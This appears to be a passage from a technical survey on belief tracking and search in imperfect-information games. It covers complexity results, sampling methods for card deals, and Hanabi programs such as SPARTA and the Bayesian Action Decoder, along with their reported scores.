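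Constructing a history that fits the public information can be hard even with a small, fixed set of world states, if policies can depend on long private histories. In a variant of the satisfiability game, a dealer privately shows Player 1 a series of random bits, one at a time. Player 1 then publicly spells out clauses, letter by letter, and everyone knows that Player 1's policy is to choose at random among the clauses that are true of those bits. The game needs only a handful of world states, because the earlier bits are kept only in Player 1's memory. But to find even one history that fits, an onlooker has to find bits that satisfy every clause.

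### Sparse and dense public trees

Solinas and colleagues call a public tree **sparse** if the number of histories that fit a public state never exceeds some polynomial in the state's length, and **dense** otherwise. They prove that a program can list all the histories in polynomial time if and only if the public tree is sparse.

The proof treats sparse and dense trees separately. If the tree is sparse, the program starts at the beginning of the game and extends partial histories one step at a time, keeping only those that match the public observation. The partial histories kept at each step all share a public state, so there are never too many of them. If the tree is dense, the list is too long for any program to write out in polynomial time.

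Poker can fall on either side of this line, because the number of deals grows polynomially with the size of the deck but exponentially with the size of the hands:

- *An ordinary deck.* In Texas hold'em with 52 cards, the number of possible deals has a fixed upper limit, so the public tree is sparse.
- *A growing deck.* If each player still receives two cards, the tree stays sparse. Doubling the deck to 104 cards gives two players about 17 times as many possible deals.
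- *Growing hands.* If the hands grow too, the tree is dense. Doubling the hands from two cards to four, with the ordinary deck, gives about 32,000 times as many deals.

The theorem is about how the work grows, so it doesn't show whether a program can list the histories of a particular game. Any game with a fixed deck and a limited number of moves has a sparse public tree, because the number of histories can't exceed some constant, though that constant may be enormous. In Skat, a three-player card game, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ ways to deal the 32 cards. Solinas and colleagues name Skat and Hearts as games with sparse trees in which enumeration is still impractical.

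A player who wants only the histories in their own information set usually has far fewer to consider, but in the worst case the problem is no easier. One can convert any game into another in which everything Player 1 sees is announced to all players, and the others ignore the announcements and act as before. The public state of the new game contains exactly the histories in Player 1's information set in the old one. Conversely, one can add a player who never acts and sees only the public observations, so that this player's information set contains exactly the histories in the public state. An efficient method for either problem would therefore give an efficient method for the other.

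Finding one of a player's possible action-observation histories can be as hard as finding a full history. Suppose we add a silent player who sees everything. Each of that player's action-observation histories corresponds to exactly one full history, so the two problems are equivalent for that player.

### Finding one legal deal

The rules of some games can make constructing a possible history much easier than in the worst case. In trick-taking games, a program can set aside the cards already played. It then only has to divide the unseen cards so that each player has the right number and no cards in a suit they have shown they lack.

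Solinas and colleagues treat this as a **maximum-flow problem**, which asks how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities. Each unit of flow represents one card. In the example with three hearts, one spade and two diamonds, the network has three layers of pipes:

1. Pipes from the source to the suits have capacities of 3 for hearts, 1 for spades and 2 for diamonds.
2. Pipes from the suits to the players exist only where a player could hold that suit. Hearts lead to both players, spades only to Player 1, and diamonds only to Player 2. Each of these pipes has a capacity of 6, the total number of unseen cards.
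3. Pipes from the players to the exit have a capacity of 3 each, the number of cards each player holds.

Suppose that the program begins by sending all three hearts to Player 1. Player 1's hand is now full, but only Player 1 can take the spade. A standard flow algorithm can fix this by undoing part of an earlier choice: it sends the spade to Player 1 and redirects one heart to Player 2. The two diamonds then fill Player 2's hand. All six cards have a place, and the flow gives the number of cards of each suit in each hand:

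| | Hearts | Spades | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 2** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The program can now choose any two hearts for Player 1. If the largest possible flow had been less than six, no legal deal would have fitted the observations. The amount of computation grows only polynomially, even if the number of legal deals is very large.

Solinas and colleagues require each player's policy to give every legal action a nonzero probability, so every deal that fits the rules is possible. If the policies ruled out some actions, a legal deal might have a reach probability of zero, which the network cannot represent.

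### Drawing deals with the right probability

Programs that can't handle a full information set commonly search from a sample of it. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the examples of Phantom Go, where programs sample the opponent's unseen moves, and bridge, where they sample the other players' cards. A sample of legal deals may still be poor. *Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space* (2024) points out that most possible states in trick-taking games make no sense under any reasonable strategy, so a program can spend a lot of time finding the few that do.

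To draw deals with the right probabilities, Solinas and colleagues use a **Markov chain**, a random process in which each step depends only on where the process is now. Their chain starts at a legal deal, which the flow method can supply, and repeats these steps:

1. List the neighbours of the current deal. To find them, the program lets one player gain a card of one suit and lose a card of another, then makes further swaps in the other hands until the number of cards in each suit is right again.
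2. Pick one of the neighbours at random.
3. Compare the reach probabilities of the two deals, and move to the new one or stay put.

If h is the current history, h′ is the proposed one and N(h) is the number of neighbours of h, the chain moves with probability

min(1, P(h′) × N(h) / (P(h) × N(h′)))

Without the neighbour counts, the chain would visit deals with many neighbours too often. The formula uses reach probabilities only as a ratio, so the program never has to add them up over all the histories that fit.

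Kuhn poker gives a simple example. Player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet from a player who always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in three. The two possible histories, in which the opponent holds the king or the jack, have reach probabilities of 3/18 and 1/18, and each is the other's only neighbour. The chain always moves from the jack to the king, and moves from the king to the jack one time in three. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain is at the king three-quarters of the time (3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 × 1). This is its long-run share of time there, and also the probability that Bayes' rule gives the king.

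Solinas and colleagues prove that their chain can reach every legal deal and that, in the long run, it visits each deal with the correct frequency. They don't prove how long the chain takes to get close to those frequencies (its **mixing time**). A chain could mix very slowly if two likely deals were connected only through very unlikely ones, since it would rarely cross from one to the other.

They tested the sampler on the trick-taking game Oh Hell, in public states with 192, 12,960 and 544,320 histories. The players' policies came from a learning algorithm that trained each player separately. They estimated the average result of the game from a given public state, repeating the task 100 times for each size. In the largest case, the sampler needed 400 deals for a good estimate, with 20 steps of the chain before each one. That is 8,000 steps in total, whereas enumeration would have to construct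 and evaluate all 544,320 histories. The sampler was nearly as accurate as sampling from the exact distribution, and more accurate than drawing deals uniformly and then weighting them by their reach probabilities.

The comparison with enumeration overstates the sampler's advantage. If the policies ignore the order of dealing, a program needs to list only 2,520 sets of hands, which is fewer than the sampler's 8,000 steps. The sampler should be most useful in games with too many histories to list, such as Oh Hell with a full deck, but the experiments didn't test games that large. Solinas and colleagues note that a good estimate of a position's value doesn't necessarily lead to better play.

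The best number of steps between samples depends on how the program uses the samples. For a fixed number of steps, keeping more of the deals along the way sometimes gave better estimates, even though successive deals were similar. If evaluating each deal requires a long search, it makes more sense to take extra steps between samples and evaluate fewer, better ones.

### What probabilities add to logical possibility

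A simpler kind of belief records only what is still possible. *Modeling Uncertainty* (Morenville and Piette, 2025) uses this kind of belief for games where players can see where the pieces are but not what they are. The program keeps a list of possible identities for each piece and limits on how many pieces can have each identity. When a player learns something, the program shortens the lists and works out the consequences.

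Suppose a player in a small version of Stratego has five hidden pieces: a flag, a bomb, a miner and two soldiers. Flags and bombs can't move. If three of the pieces have moved, they must be the miner and the soldiers, so the other two are the flag and the bomb, although the opponent can't tell which is which.

The lists alone don't show how likely each identity is. If the program chooses between "miner" and "soldier" with equal probability for one of the moved pieces, it will pick the miner too often, because the correct probability is one in three if all arrangements are equally likely. Morenville and Piette therefore built a second version that estimates these probabilities using **belief propagation**, which repeatedly adjusts the estimate for each piece to fit the limits and the estimates for the other pieces. The results are approximate, but an exact count would require going through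 all the arrangements.

Exact probabilities can be hard to compute even when a belief can be stored compactly. Bonet and Geffner give the example of Minesweeper, where each number the player uncovers depends on at most nine cells. If mines appear independently in each cell, a program can represent its belief exactly using one table of at most 2⁹ = 512 entries for each cell. A board of 480 cells then needs fewer than 250,000 entries, although there are 2⁴⁸⁰ possible patterns of mines. Tracking beliefs in Minesweeper is still NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as satisfiability. The difficulty comes from combining overlapping tables, which the program has to do to find the chance of a mine in one cell.

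Morenville and Piette compared their two versions in the small Stratego game and in Goofspiel, where players bid for prizes by choosing cards at the same time. Each version gave complete positions to two general-purpose search methods. One method played out random games after each possible action, and the other built a search tree for each sampled position.

| Game | Search method | Win rate with probabilities against the version without them |
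|---|---|---|
| Small Stratego | Random games | 50.2% |
| | Search trees | 50.9% |
| Goofspiel | Random games | 50.1% |
| | Search trees | 50.9% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The search method mattered much more. In Goofspiel, search trees beat random games about 80% of the time, whichever version supplied the positions.

This is weak evidence against using probabilities in general. The programs sampled only ten positions per move, so small errors in the odds would have been hard to notice. More importantly, the probabilities came only from counting pieces and applying the rules. They left out the policy factor, so a piece that a player seemed to be protecting was rated no more likely to be the flag.

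Inferences from players' choices have helped in Skat. In *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (2019), Solinas, Rebstock and Buro trained a neural network on human games to predict where each card was, and used its predictions to sample likelier deals. This made their program substantially stronger at cardplay. However, *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2019) warns that such inferences make a program more exploitable, since a clever opponent can play misleadingly.

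Some programs use expectations about sensible play to narrow their lists of possibilities. *Inner-Learning* (Edelkamp, 2026) describes a Skat program that records which players could hold each card, along with upper and lower limits on how many cards a player holds from groups such as trumps. Some of the limits follow from counting. If an opponent has five unknown cards, and only three of the cards they could hold are not trumps, they must have at least two trumps. Other limits are rules of thumb. In one type of Skat game, only the jacks are trumps. If the player who chose that game leads an ace before any jacks have appeared, the program assumes they have at most one of the two black jacks.

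In more than 80,000 games of self-play, the program's win rate rose from 84.65% with the original, hand-coded inferences to 85.84% with the full set of rules. Six rules about groups of cards accounted for 0.71 of those 1.19 percentage points. Most of the rest came from rewriting the original inferences, which also corrected three programming errors. The extra rules barely increased the running time of about 0.4 seconds per game.

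Edelkamp argues that adding rules can only make the program's beliefs more precise, because a deal that any rule excludes stays excluded. But the program treats its rules of thumb as certain, so an opponent who plays unusually could make it permanently exclude the true deal. Self-play is a poor test for this problem, because the opponents choose their cards the same way the program does.

Constraints can also help a program list histories. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) presents a search method that needs every history that fits the public state, and proposes using a constraint solver to find them in games such as Goofspiel and Battleships. With the solver, the program doesn't have to store beliefs from earlier searches, but the list of histories can still be too long to use.

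### Tracking beliefs and playing well

A game can be easy to play even if it is hard to track. In the satisfiability game, Player 2 has only one action at each step, so they can't make a mistake even if they know nothing about what Player 1 chose.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies how hard it is to find the best policies for a team whose members see different things. An earlier version, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, has a shorter proof based on a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of various types can cover a square grid when only certain types may sit next to each other and a particular type must go in the top left corner.

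In the game version, two teammates each privately learn a random location on the grid, one bit at a time. Each then names a type of tile for their own location. The team loses a point if it breaks any of these rules:

- If the locations are the same, the tiles must match.
- If Player 1's location is the top left corner, Player 1 must name the required type.
- If Player 2's location is directly to the right of Player 1's or directly below it, the two tiles must be allowed to sit together in that arrangement.

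Belief tracking is trivial in this game, because each player knows that their teammate's location is equally likely to be any square. But the team is sure to lose nothing only if both players answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the players learn their locations in 40 steps, but a policy has to specify a tile for each of 1,048,576 squares. The game has a short description because it stores how the two locations are related and discards the locations themselves.

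Bernstein and colleagues compare this with decision problems for a single player. All three results are for games with fewer steps than world states:

| Who decides | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| One player who sees the state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One player who sees only part of it | PSPACE-complete: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Two or more teammates who see different things | NEXP-complete |

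Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so the team problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Known methods for problems this hard can take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. The 2002 paper shows that the problem is just as hard for two players who could work out the complete state by pooling their observations.

Garrido-Merchán attributes the increase in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A coordinator who works from the public belief gives the team such a state, but then faces the same difficulty in choosing prescriptions. In the tiling game, nothing about the locations is public, so each prescription must assign a tile to every square on the grid.

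Sharing every observation at every step would remove this difficulty, but Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that merely adding some form of communication did not lower the worst-case difficulty in any of the classes of problem they studied. Restricting the problems helped more, since polynomial-time solutions exist for some classes in which each player's actions and observations don't affect the others' and the team is trying to reach a particular goal.

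Hanabi can be difficult even without hidden information. Baffier, Chiu and colleagues (2016), in *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards*, analyse a solitaire version in which the player knows the order of the entire deck. The player draws the cards one by one and can play, discard or store each one, but can store only a limited number. The problem is to decide whether the player can complete every stack.

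The real deck has only 50 cards, so a computer could in principle answer this question within a fixed time limit by trying every possibility. Baffier and colleagues therefore let the numbers of colours and ranks grow. The problem is then NP-complete, even if the player can store only two cards and the deck has at most two copies of each card.

Duplicates are essential to this result. If every card is unique, the player can't win after discarding a card they still need, so they should play each card as soon as possible and store it until then. They win unless they run out of space in their hand. With duplicates, they must decide whether to store a card or discard it and wait for another copy, and each choice affects how much space they have later. The problem is also easy if there is only one colour. Baffier and colleagues' general algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of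 colours and fixed hand size, so the hard cases require the number of colours or the hand size to grow.

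## Exact belief tracking in Hanabi

In ordinary two-player Hanabi, a computer can list every hand a player might hold and keep the list exact for the whole game. Lerer and colleagues showed this in 2019 with SPARTA, short for "Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents". SPARTA starts from a blueprint policy that both players know and uses exact beliefs to look for better moves during the game. Few enough hands fit what a player has observed for a program to store them all, although researchers usually consider exact beliefs out of reach in problems with as many states as Hanabi.

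### How the list of hands changes

Suppose that Alice searches while her partner, Bob, follows the blueprint. The blueprint is deterministic, so it gives exactly one action for each situation. Alice's program keeps a weight for each hand she might hold and updates the list in four ways:

1. *Count the cards.* At the start, Alice can see Bob's five cards, so her hand must come from the other 45. The program lists every possible hand and weights it by the number of ways to deal it.
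2. *Apply the hints.* When Bob gives Alice a hint, the program deletes every hand that contradicts it.
3. *Run Bob's policy.* For each remaining hand, the program works out what Bob would have seen and what the blueprint would have had him do. If that differs from what he did, the program deletes the hand.
4. *Account for new cards.* When Alice plays or discards a card, she sees what it was, and the program deletes the hands with a different card in that position. It then extends each remaining hand with every card she might have drawn. When Bob draws a card, the program adjusts the weights, because Alice can see one more card.

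The third step applies to everything Bob does. If he discards when he could have given a hint, for example, Alice can rule out every hand that would have led him to give one.

Suppose Bob's first move is to tell Alice that only her second card is red. Of the 8,964,050 hands that fit the public information at the start, 750,680 fit the hint. If Bob, under the blueprint, gives such a hint only when the card is playable, the card must be the red 1, and at most 150,136 hands remain.

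This is the two-part update described earlier, with a policy factor that is always 0 or 1. According to Lerer and colleagues, these updates require about two million blueprint evaluations per game.

### Choosing a move

To choose Alice's next action, SPARTA draws hands from the list in proportion to their weights. For each action she could take, it simulates the rest of the game at least 100 times, with both players following the blueprint after that action, and averages the scores. It then stops simulating any action whose average is more than two standard deviations below the best. Alice departs from the blueprint only if another action averages more than 0.05 points higher than the blueprint's action. Together, these two rules cut the number of simulations by a factor of ten.

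With an exact belief and unlimited simulations, this search can't lower the team's expected score. The blueprint's own action is one of the options, so the best option is worth at least as much as following the blueprint. The same is true each time a player searches. With a limited number of simulations, SPARTA may sometimes pick a worse action by mistake. Lerer and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss:

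V_search − V_blueprint ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N

V is the expected score, T the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per move. The bound on the loss shrinks to zero as N grows, but it is very loose. For a 60-turn game with 20 actions, scores from 0 to 25 and 10,000 simulations per move, it allows a loss of 600 points. Lowering the bound to a tenth of a point would take 3.6 × 10¹¹ simulations per move. The evidence that search helps in practice comes from experiments, in which the predicted score started at the blueprint's average and rose as the game went on.

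### Two lists instead of 62 trillion pairs

Alice's list is a private belief, because it takes Bob's hand into account. For Bob to search too, the players also need the public belief, which covers both hands. They can store it as two lists of weights instead of listing every pair of hands.

To see why this works, let a be Alice's hand and b be Bob's. Alice sees b but not a, so the probability that she would have acted as she did depends only on b and the public information. Call it w_B(b). Similarly, let w_A(a) be the probability that Bob would have acted as he did if Alice held a. A hint also describes only one hand, so it sets weights to zero in only one of the lists. The one remaining factor is D(a, b), the number of ways to deal both hands from the cards that are not yet public. The public belief is therefore

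B(a, b) ∝ D(a, b) × w_A(a) × w_B(b)

where ∝ means that the program still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The program can calculate D from the card counts on demand, so it has to store only w_A and w_B, each a list of at most 8,964,050 entries. D corrects for both hands coming from the same deck. If each player holds one of the two green 2s, there are 2 × 1 = 2 ways to deal them, whereas counting each hand separately would give 2 × 2 = 4. To recover Alice's private belief, the program fixes b at the hand she sees and multiplies each w_A(a) by D(a, b).

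A policy can depend on everything a player has seen, including cards that the partner no longer holds. *Learned Belief Search* points out that the public record and the partner's current hand are enough to reconstruct what the player has seen, since everyone sees each card that leaves a hand. The list of possible hands therefore doesn't need to be longer.

The method doesn't work for larger teams. If Cara joins the game, Alice's actions depend on Bob's and Cara's hands, so the program needs a weight for every possible pair of their hands. In a team of three or more, one player can still search, because that player sees all the other hands and needs to list only the possibilities for their own.

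### When both players search

If both players search independently, their beliefs become inaccurate. In the third step of the update, Bob might even delete the hand he actually holds. *Learned Belief Search* tested independent search with beliefs estimated by a neural network. The average score was 24.48 when one player searched and 24.34 when both did.

The players avoid this by repeating each other's searches. Facebook AI (2019) describes how this works over the first three turns:

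1. Alice searches, using a belief based only on card counts, and takes action A.
2. Bob goes through every hand he might hold and repeats the search Alice would have done if she had seen it. He keeps the hands for which that search leads to A. Then he searches and takes action B.
3. Alice needs to know which of her possible hands would have led Bob to B. His choice also depended on what he believed about his own hand, so she has to repeat all his calculations from turn 2.

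Alice must consider hands that she can see Bob doesn't have, because he may think he has them. The players also use the same random seed, so that repeating a search gives the same answer.

Lerer and colleagues call this repetition a **range-search**. To limit the work, the players agree on a cap in advance. In the simplest version, a player searches only if the number of hands they might be looking at, judging from public information, is within the cap, and otherwise follows the blueprint. Both players can work out this number, so each knows whether the other searched. But the cap might rule out search on so many turns that the team would do better to let just one player search.

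### Delayed updates

Lerer and colleagues solve this problem by letting players postpone the range-search. Alice can search on the first turn even if there are too many hands for Bob to check. He follows the blueprint for now, while Alice keeps searching on her turns. As the players give hints and reveal cards, they rule out more of the hands Bob could have held on the first turn.

Once the number of possible hands is within the cap, both players repeat Alice's first search for each of those hands. They then repeat her later searches in order, as far as the cap allows. When they have caught up, Bob can search too. If his search then takes too much computation to repeat, Alice follows the blueprint until they have caught up with him. At least one player can therefore always search.

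With a cap of zero, the players never catch up, so whoever moves first is the only one who searches. Higher caps allow more searching but cost more. Lerer and colleagues measured this with SmartBot, a hand-written program based on human conventions, as the blueprint:

| Cap | Turns with search | Simulated games per real game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3 million | 24.30 |
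| 400 | 65.1% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 180 million | 24.48 |

Raising the cap from zero to 10,000 added 0.27 points and took about 1,200 times as many simulations. A cap of 400 added 0.19 points with 7% of the simulations used at 10,000. A game took about 2 core-hours with one player searching (about three minutes on one of the 40-core machines used in the experiments) and about 90 core-hours with a cap of 10,000 (about two and a quarter hours on the same machine).

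Most of this extra work is spent on hands that no player actually holds. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) see this as a basic weakness of planning from public beliefs, because the program has to divide its computing time among all the situations the players might be in, and the number of situations grows with the amount of hidden information.

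### How much search improved the scores

Search improved every blueprint Lerer and colleagues tried. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of games with a perfect 25. The cap was 2,000 when both players searched.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| CloneBot | 23.32 (40.6%) | 24.37 (64.6%) | not tested |
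| DQN | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

DQN and SAD (the Simplified Action Decoder of Hu and Foerster) are neural networks trained by self-play. SAD held the previous record. CloneBot is a neural network trained to imitate SmartBot with one player searching. It plays better than SmartBot without any search, though not as well as the search it imitates. Adding search to CloneBot gave a better result than adding it to SmartBot.

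Letting one player search produced most of the improvement. It also raised the average score of larger teams that used SAD as the blueprint, from 23.99 to 24.61 with three players, from 23.81 to 24.49 with four, and from 23.01 to 23.91 with five.

There is little evidence for Facebook AI's claim that the program had surpassed elite human players. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that the best pairs might get a perfect score in 60% to 70% of games if they aimed for it, but there are no reliable statistics to check this estimate against.

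### Where exact tracking breaks down

*Learned Belief Search* ran SPARTA on versions of two-player Hanabi with larger hands. Only one player searched, and the program had five CPU cores, one GPU and 64 GB of memory.

| Cards per hand | Possible hands at the start | Score without search | Score with exact search | Time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 million | 24.08 | 24.52 | 215 seconds |
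| 6 | 214 million | 24.57 | 24.82 | 1,747 seconds |
| 7 | 5.1 billion | 23.67 | none | out of memory |

Scores rise when players hold six cards because each hint tends to reveal more. The seven-card version allows only four hint tokens because the blueprint policy would be almost perfect with more. Going from five cards to six multiplied the number of possible hands by 24 but increased the running time only eightfold.

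The seven-card version ran out of memory because SPARTA stores every possible hand and, for each one, an internal state of the blueprint. The blueprint is an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network whose internal state carries a summary of the game so far from turn to turn. This state can depend on which cards the partner has seen, so SPARTA keeps a separate one for each hand.

These summaries can take up far more space than the hands themselves. A single LSTM layer with 512 units, the size used for the standard game, has a state of 1,024 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes at standard precision. At that size, 64 GB can hold at most 16 million summaries, enough for all five-card hands but not for all six-card hands. The six-card games presumably fit in memory only because early hints eliminated most of the possibilities.

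A program that used less memory might handle larger hands. The LSTMs in this experiment take in only public information, so in principle every hand could share one summary. But with seven cards, the list of hands would still be a problem, because five billion hands would take up about 56 GB at one byte per card and four bytes per weight.

### Later results with exact beliefs

A better blueprint raised the score further. *Learned Belief Search* trained a larger network for 72 hours, which averaged 24.42 points without search. With one player searching from exact beliefs, the average rose to 24.66, and a game took 364 seconds. Search added more points to weaker blueprints, but their scores stayed lower. A network trained for an hour improved from 15.38 to 19.53.

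Another limitation of SPARTA is that it assumes, when evaluating an action, that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards, so it can't discover an unusual hint that works only if the partner gives an unusual response. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, estimate that checking every joint plan for two moves would mean considering about 20²⁰ possibilities. Their program instead draws deals from the public belief and retrains the blueprint network for the current situation, which changes both players' policies together.

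With the same blueprint and about the same computing time per game, this joint search averaged 24.62 (standard error 0.03), compared with 24.61 (standard error 0.02) for SPARTA with both players searching. The difference could easily be due to chance. In a harder version with only two hint tokens, joint search scored perfectly in 31.0% of games, compared with 26.9% for SPARTA, which suggests that coordinated changes can help. Fickinger and colleagues simplified the task by running the joint search once and giving both players the result.

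*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) used SPARTA's exact beliefs to search for strong moves that still resemble human play. Its blueprint imitates human players, and the search penalizes straying too far from the blueprint. The resulting program predicted human moves at least as well as the blueprint did and scored much higher in self-play.

### The best scores today

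Ataraxos, the system that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built for Stratego and other games, averages 24.654 in two-player Hanabi when both players search using beliefs estimated by a neural network. This is level with the 24.66 that search with exact beliefs reached in 2021, though Sokota and colleagues describe it as a new record.

*Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports the best two-player score so far, 24.777, averaged over three training runs with 5,000 test games each. The program chooses each move with a single pass through a neural network, without searching or keeping an explicit list of possible hands.

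| Year | Source | Beliefs and search | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Lerer and colleagues | Exact beliefs, both players search | 24.61 | 75.5% |
| 2021 | *Learned Belief Search* | Exact beliefs, one player searches | 24.66 | not given |
| 2021 | Fickinger and colleagues | Public belief, joint search | 24.62 | 75.9% |
| 2025 | Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues | Estimated beliefs, both players search | 24.65 | 77.5% |
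| 2026 | Fan and Farina | No explicit beliefs, no search | 24.78 | 84.7% |

Some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score impossible, and nobody knows the highest average score that any policy could reach, so it is unknown how much scores can still improve.

In larger teams, exact search still does well when the blueprint is a **hat-coding** strategy, named after puzzles in which people work out the colour of their own hats. The players agree on a rule that turns each hand into a number, which stands for an instruction such as "play your second card". The player giving a hint adds up the numbers for all the hands they see, starting again from zero when the total passes a fixed limit, and chooses a hint that signals the result. A single hint can instruct the whole team because each teammate sees all the other hands in the total and can subtract their numbers to find their own.

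*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists average scores for a hat-coding program combined with SPARTA: 24.83 with three players, 24.96 with four and 24.94 with five. Fan and Farina report 24.96, 24.95 and 24.86 for their network. They write that these scores exceed every published result they know of, but their comparison omits the hat-coding program, which with SPARTA scores 0.01 higher with four players and 0.08 higher with five.

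## Approximate beliefs from independence assumptions and neural networks

Exact tracking fails once the list of possible hands no longer fits in memory. A program can then keep an approximate belief, which takes far less space but gives some histories the wrong probability. Most work on approximate beliefs in Hanabi dates from 2019 to 2022. The methods differ in the errors they make and in whether their beliefs stay accurate when players change their policies during the game.

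### Treating cards as independent

Foerster and colleagues use a simple approximation in their 2019 program, the Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD. Instead of storing a probability for every pair of hands, BAD keeps a separate table for each of the ten cards in a two-player game, with the probability that the card is of each of the 25 types. If f₁ to f₁₀ are the types of the ten cards, it approximates the probability of a complete deal by multiplying:

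B(f₁, …, f₁₀) ≈ B₁(f₁) × B₂(f₂) × … × B₁₀(f₁₀)

The program therefore needs only about 250 numbers. But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the cards are independent, and they aren't, because they all come from the same deck.

The simplest version of the tables, which Foerster and colleagues call V0, is a grounded belief for one card at a time:

V0ᵢ(f) ∝ C(f) × Hᵢ(f)

C(f) is the number of copies of type f that are not yet public. Hᵢ(f) is 1 if the hints so far allow card i to be of type f, and 0 otherwise. This version ignores the fact that the other cards in the players' hands use up some of those copies. The next version, V1, subtracts the number of copies that the other cards probably account for:

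V1ᵢ(f) ∝ (C(f) − Σ V1ⱼ(f)) × Hᵢ(f), summing over every other card j

Each table now depends on the others, so the program starts from V0 and repeats the calculation until the tables stop changing or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

For example, take a simplified position with a single hand of two cards and two more cards in the draw pile. The four unseen cards are the red 5, the blue 5 and two white 4s. A hint has shown that the older card is a 5, and the player drew the newer card after that hint. The probabilities for the newer card are:

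| Newer card | V0 | V1 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| red 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| blue 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| white 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

V0 counts the four unseen cards. V1 also accounts for the older card being one of the two 5s by subtracting half a copy from each 5's count. The result is exact here because three cards always remain for the newer position, whichever 5 the older card is. When hints restrict several cards at once, V1 is usually only approximate.

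Even when the probabilities for each card are right, multiplying them gives the wrong belief about the whole hand. The older card is the red 5 with probability 1/2 and the newer card is the red 5 with probability 1/6, so a hand with two red 5s gets probability 1/12, although the deck has only one red 5. A hand with two blue 5s also gets 1/12, so a sixth of the total probability goes to impossible hands. BAD therefore draws five times as many random hands from its tables as it needs and discards the impossible ones.

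### Adding inference from actions

V0 and V1 leave out the policy factor. The third version, V2, brings it in by multiplying each entry in the tables by a likelihood Lᵢ(f). Whenever a player acts, BAD samples hands from its current belief and checks what the player's prescription would have called for with each one. It then updates the likelihood:

new Lᵢ(f) = old Lᵢ(f) × (share of sampled hands with f in position i that lead to the observed action)

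Suppose a teammate's action fits every sampled hand in which the newer card is a white 4, but only half of those in which it is a 5. The weights for the red 5, blue 5 and white 4 become 1/6 × 1/2, 1/6 × 1/2 and 2/3 × 1. After rescaling, the white 4 has a probability of 80% and each 5 has 10%. BAD then mixes in 1% of V1 to keep the calculation stable. This also prevents a card's probability from dropping to zero because the sample missed the hands that would have supported it.

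BAD's tables fail to record some messages. Suppose two cards are each equally likely to be red or blue, and a teammate discards only if the cards' colours match. After a discard, the exact belief is that both cards are red or both are blue. But each card on its own is still equally likely to be either colour, so BAD's tables don't change.

Foerster and colleagues compared BAD with FireFlower, the best hand-written program for two players at the time, and with two programs that received V0 or V1 beliefs and used an LSTM to remember earlier turns. BAD's network has no such memory, so it relies on the belief to carry information forward.

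| Program | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| FireFlower | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| LSTM with V0 beliefs | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| LSTM with V1 beliefs | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.174 | 58.6% |

These scores use the lenient rule. Under the published rule, BAD averaged 23.917, although it had not trained for that rule. The two rules' scores for a lost game differ by at most 24 points, so the difference between the averages implies that BAD lost all three lives in at least 1% of its games.

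V2 left about 40% less uncertainty about the players' hands than grounded information did. Foerster and colleagues conclude that roughly 40% of the information came from conventions. One convention is easy to see in the game records. After a BAD player hints red or yellow, the partner's next move more than 80% of the time is to play their newest card, whatever its colour. The hint therefore identifies a playable card that the partner usually knows very little about.

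David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, studied some of BAD's games and found its early play very strong but its endgames weaker. In one game the team was close to winning, a player gave a hint whose main effect was to make the partner's belief about a card less accurate. The partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu suspected that training had not corrected such mistakes because they lower the average score so little. Losing the first copy of a 4 usually matters only if the other copy is at the bottom of the draw pile.

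### Tracking a sample of histories

Another approach is to keep complete histories, but only some of them. A **particle filter** starts with a random sample of possible histories, called particles, and updates the sample as the game goes on:

1. It moves each particle forward by one step, choosing any chance events at random.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of what the player has just observed. If another player acted, this includes the probability that their policy gives to that action in that particle.
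3. It draws a new sample from the particles in proportion to their weights, so likely histories appear several times and unlikely ones tend to disappear.

Because each particle is a complete history, the filter can represent connections between cards that BAD's tables lose. If a discard shows that two cards match, the filter drops the particles in which they don't.

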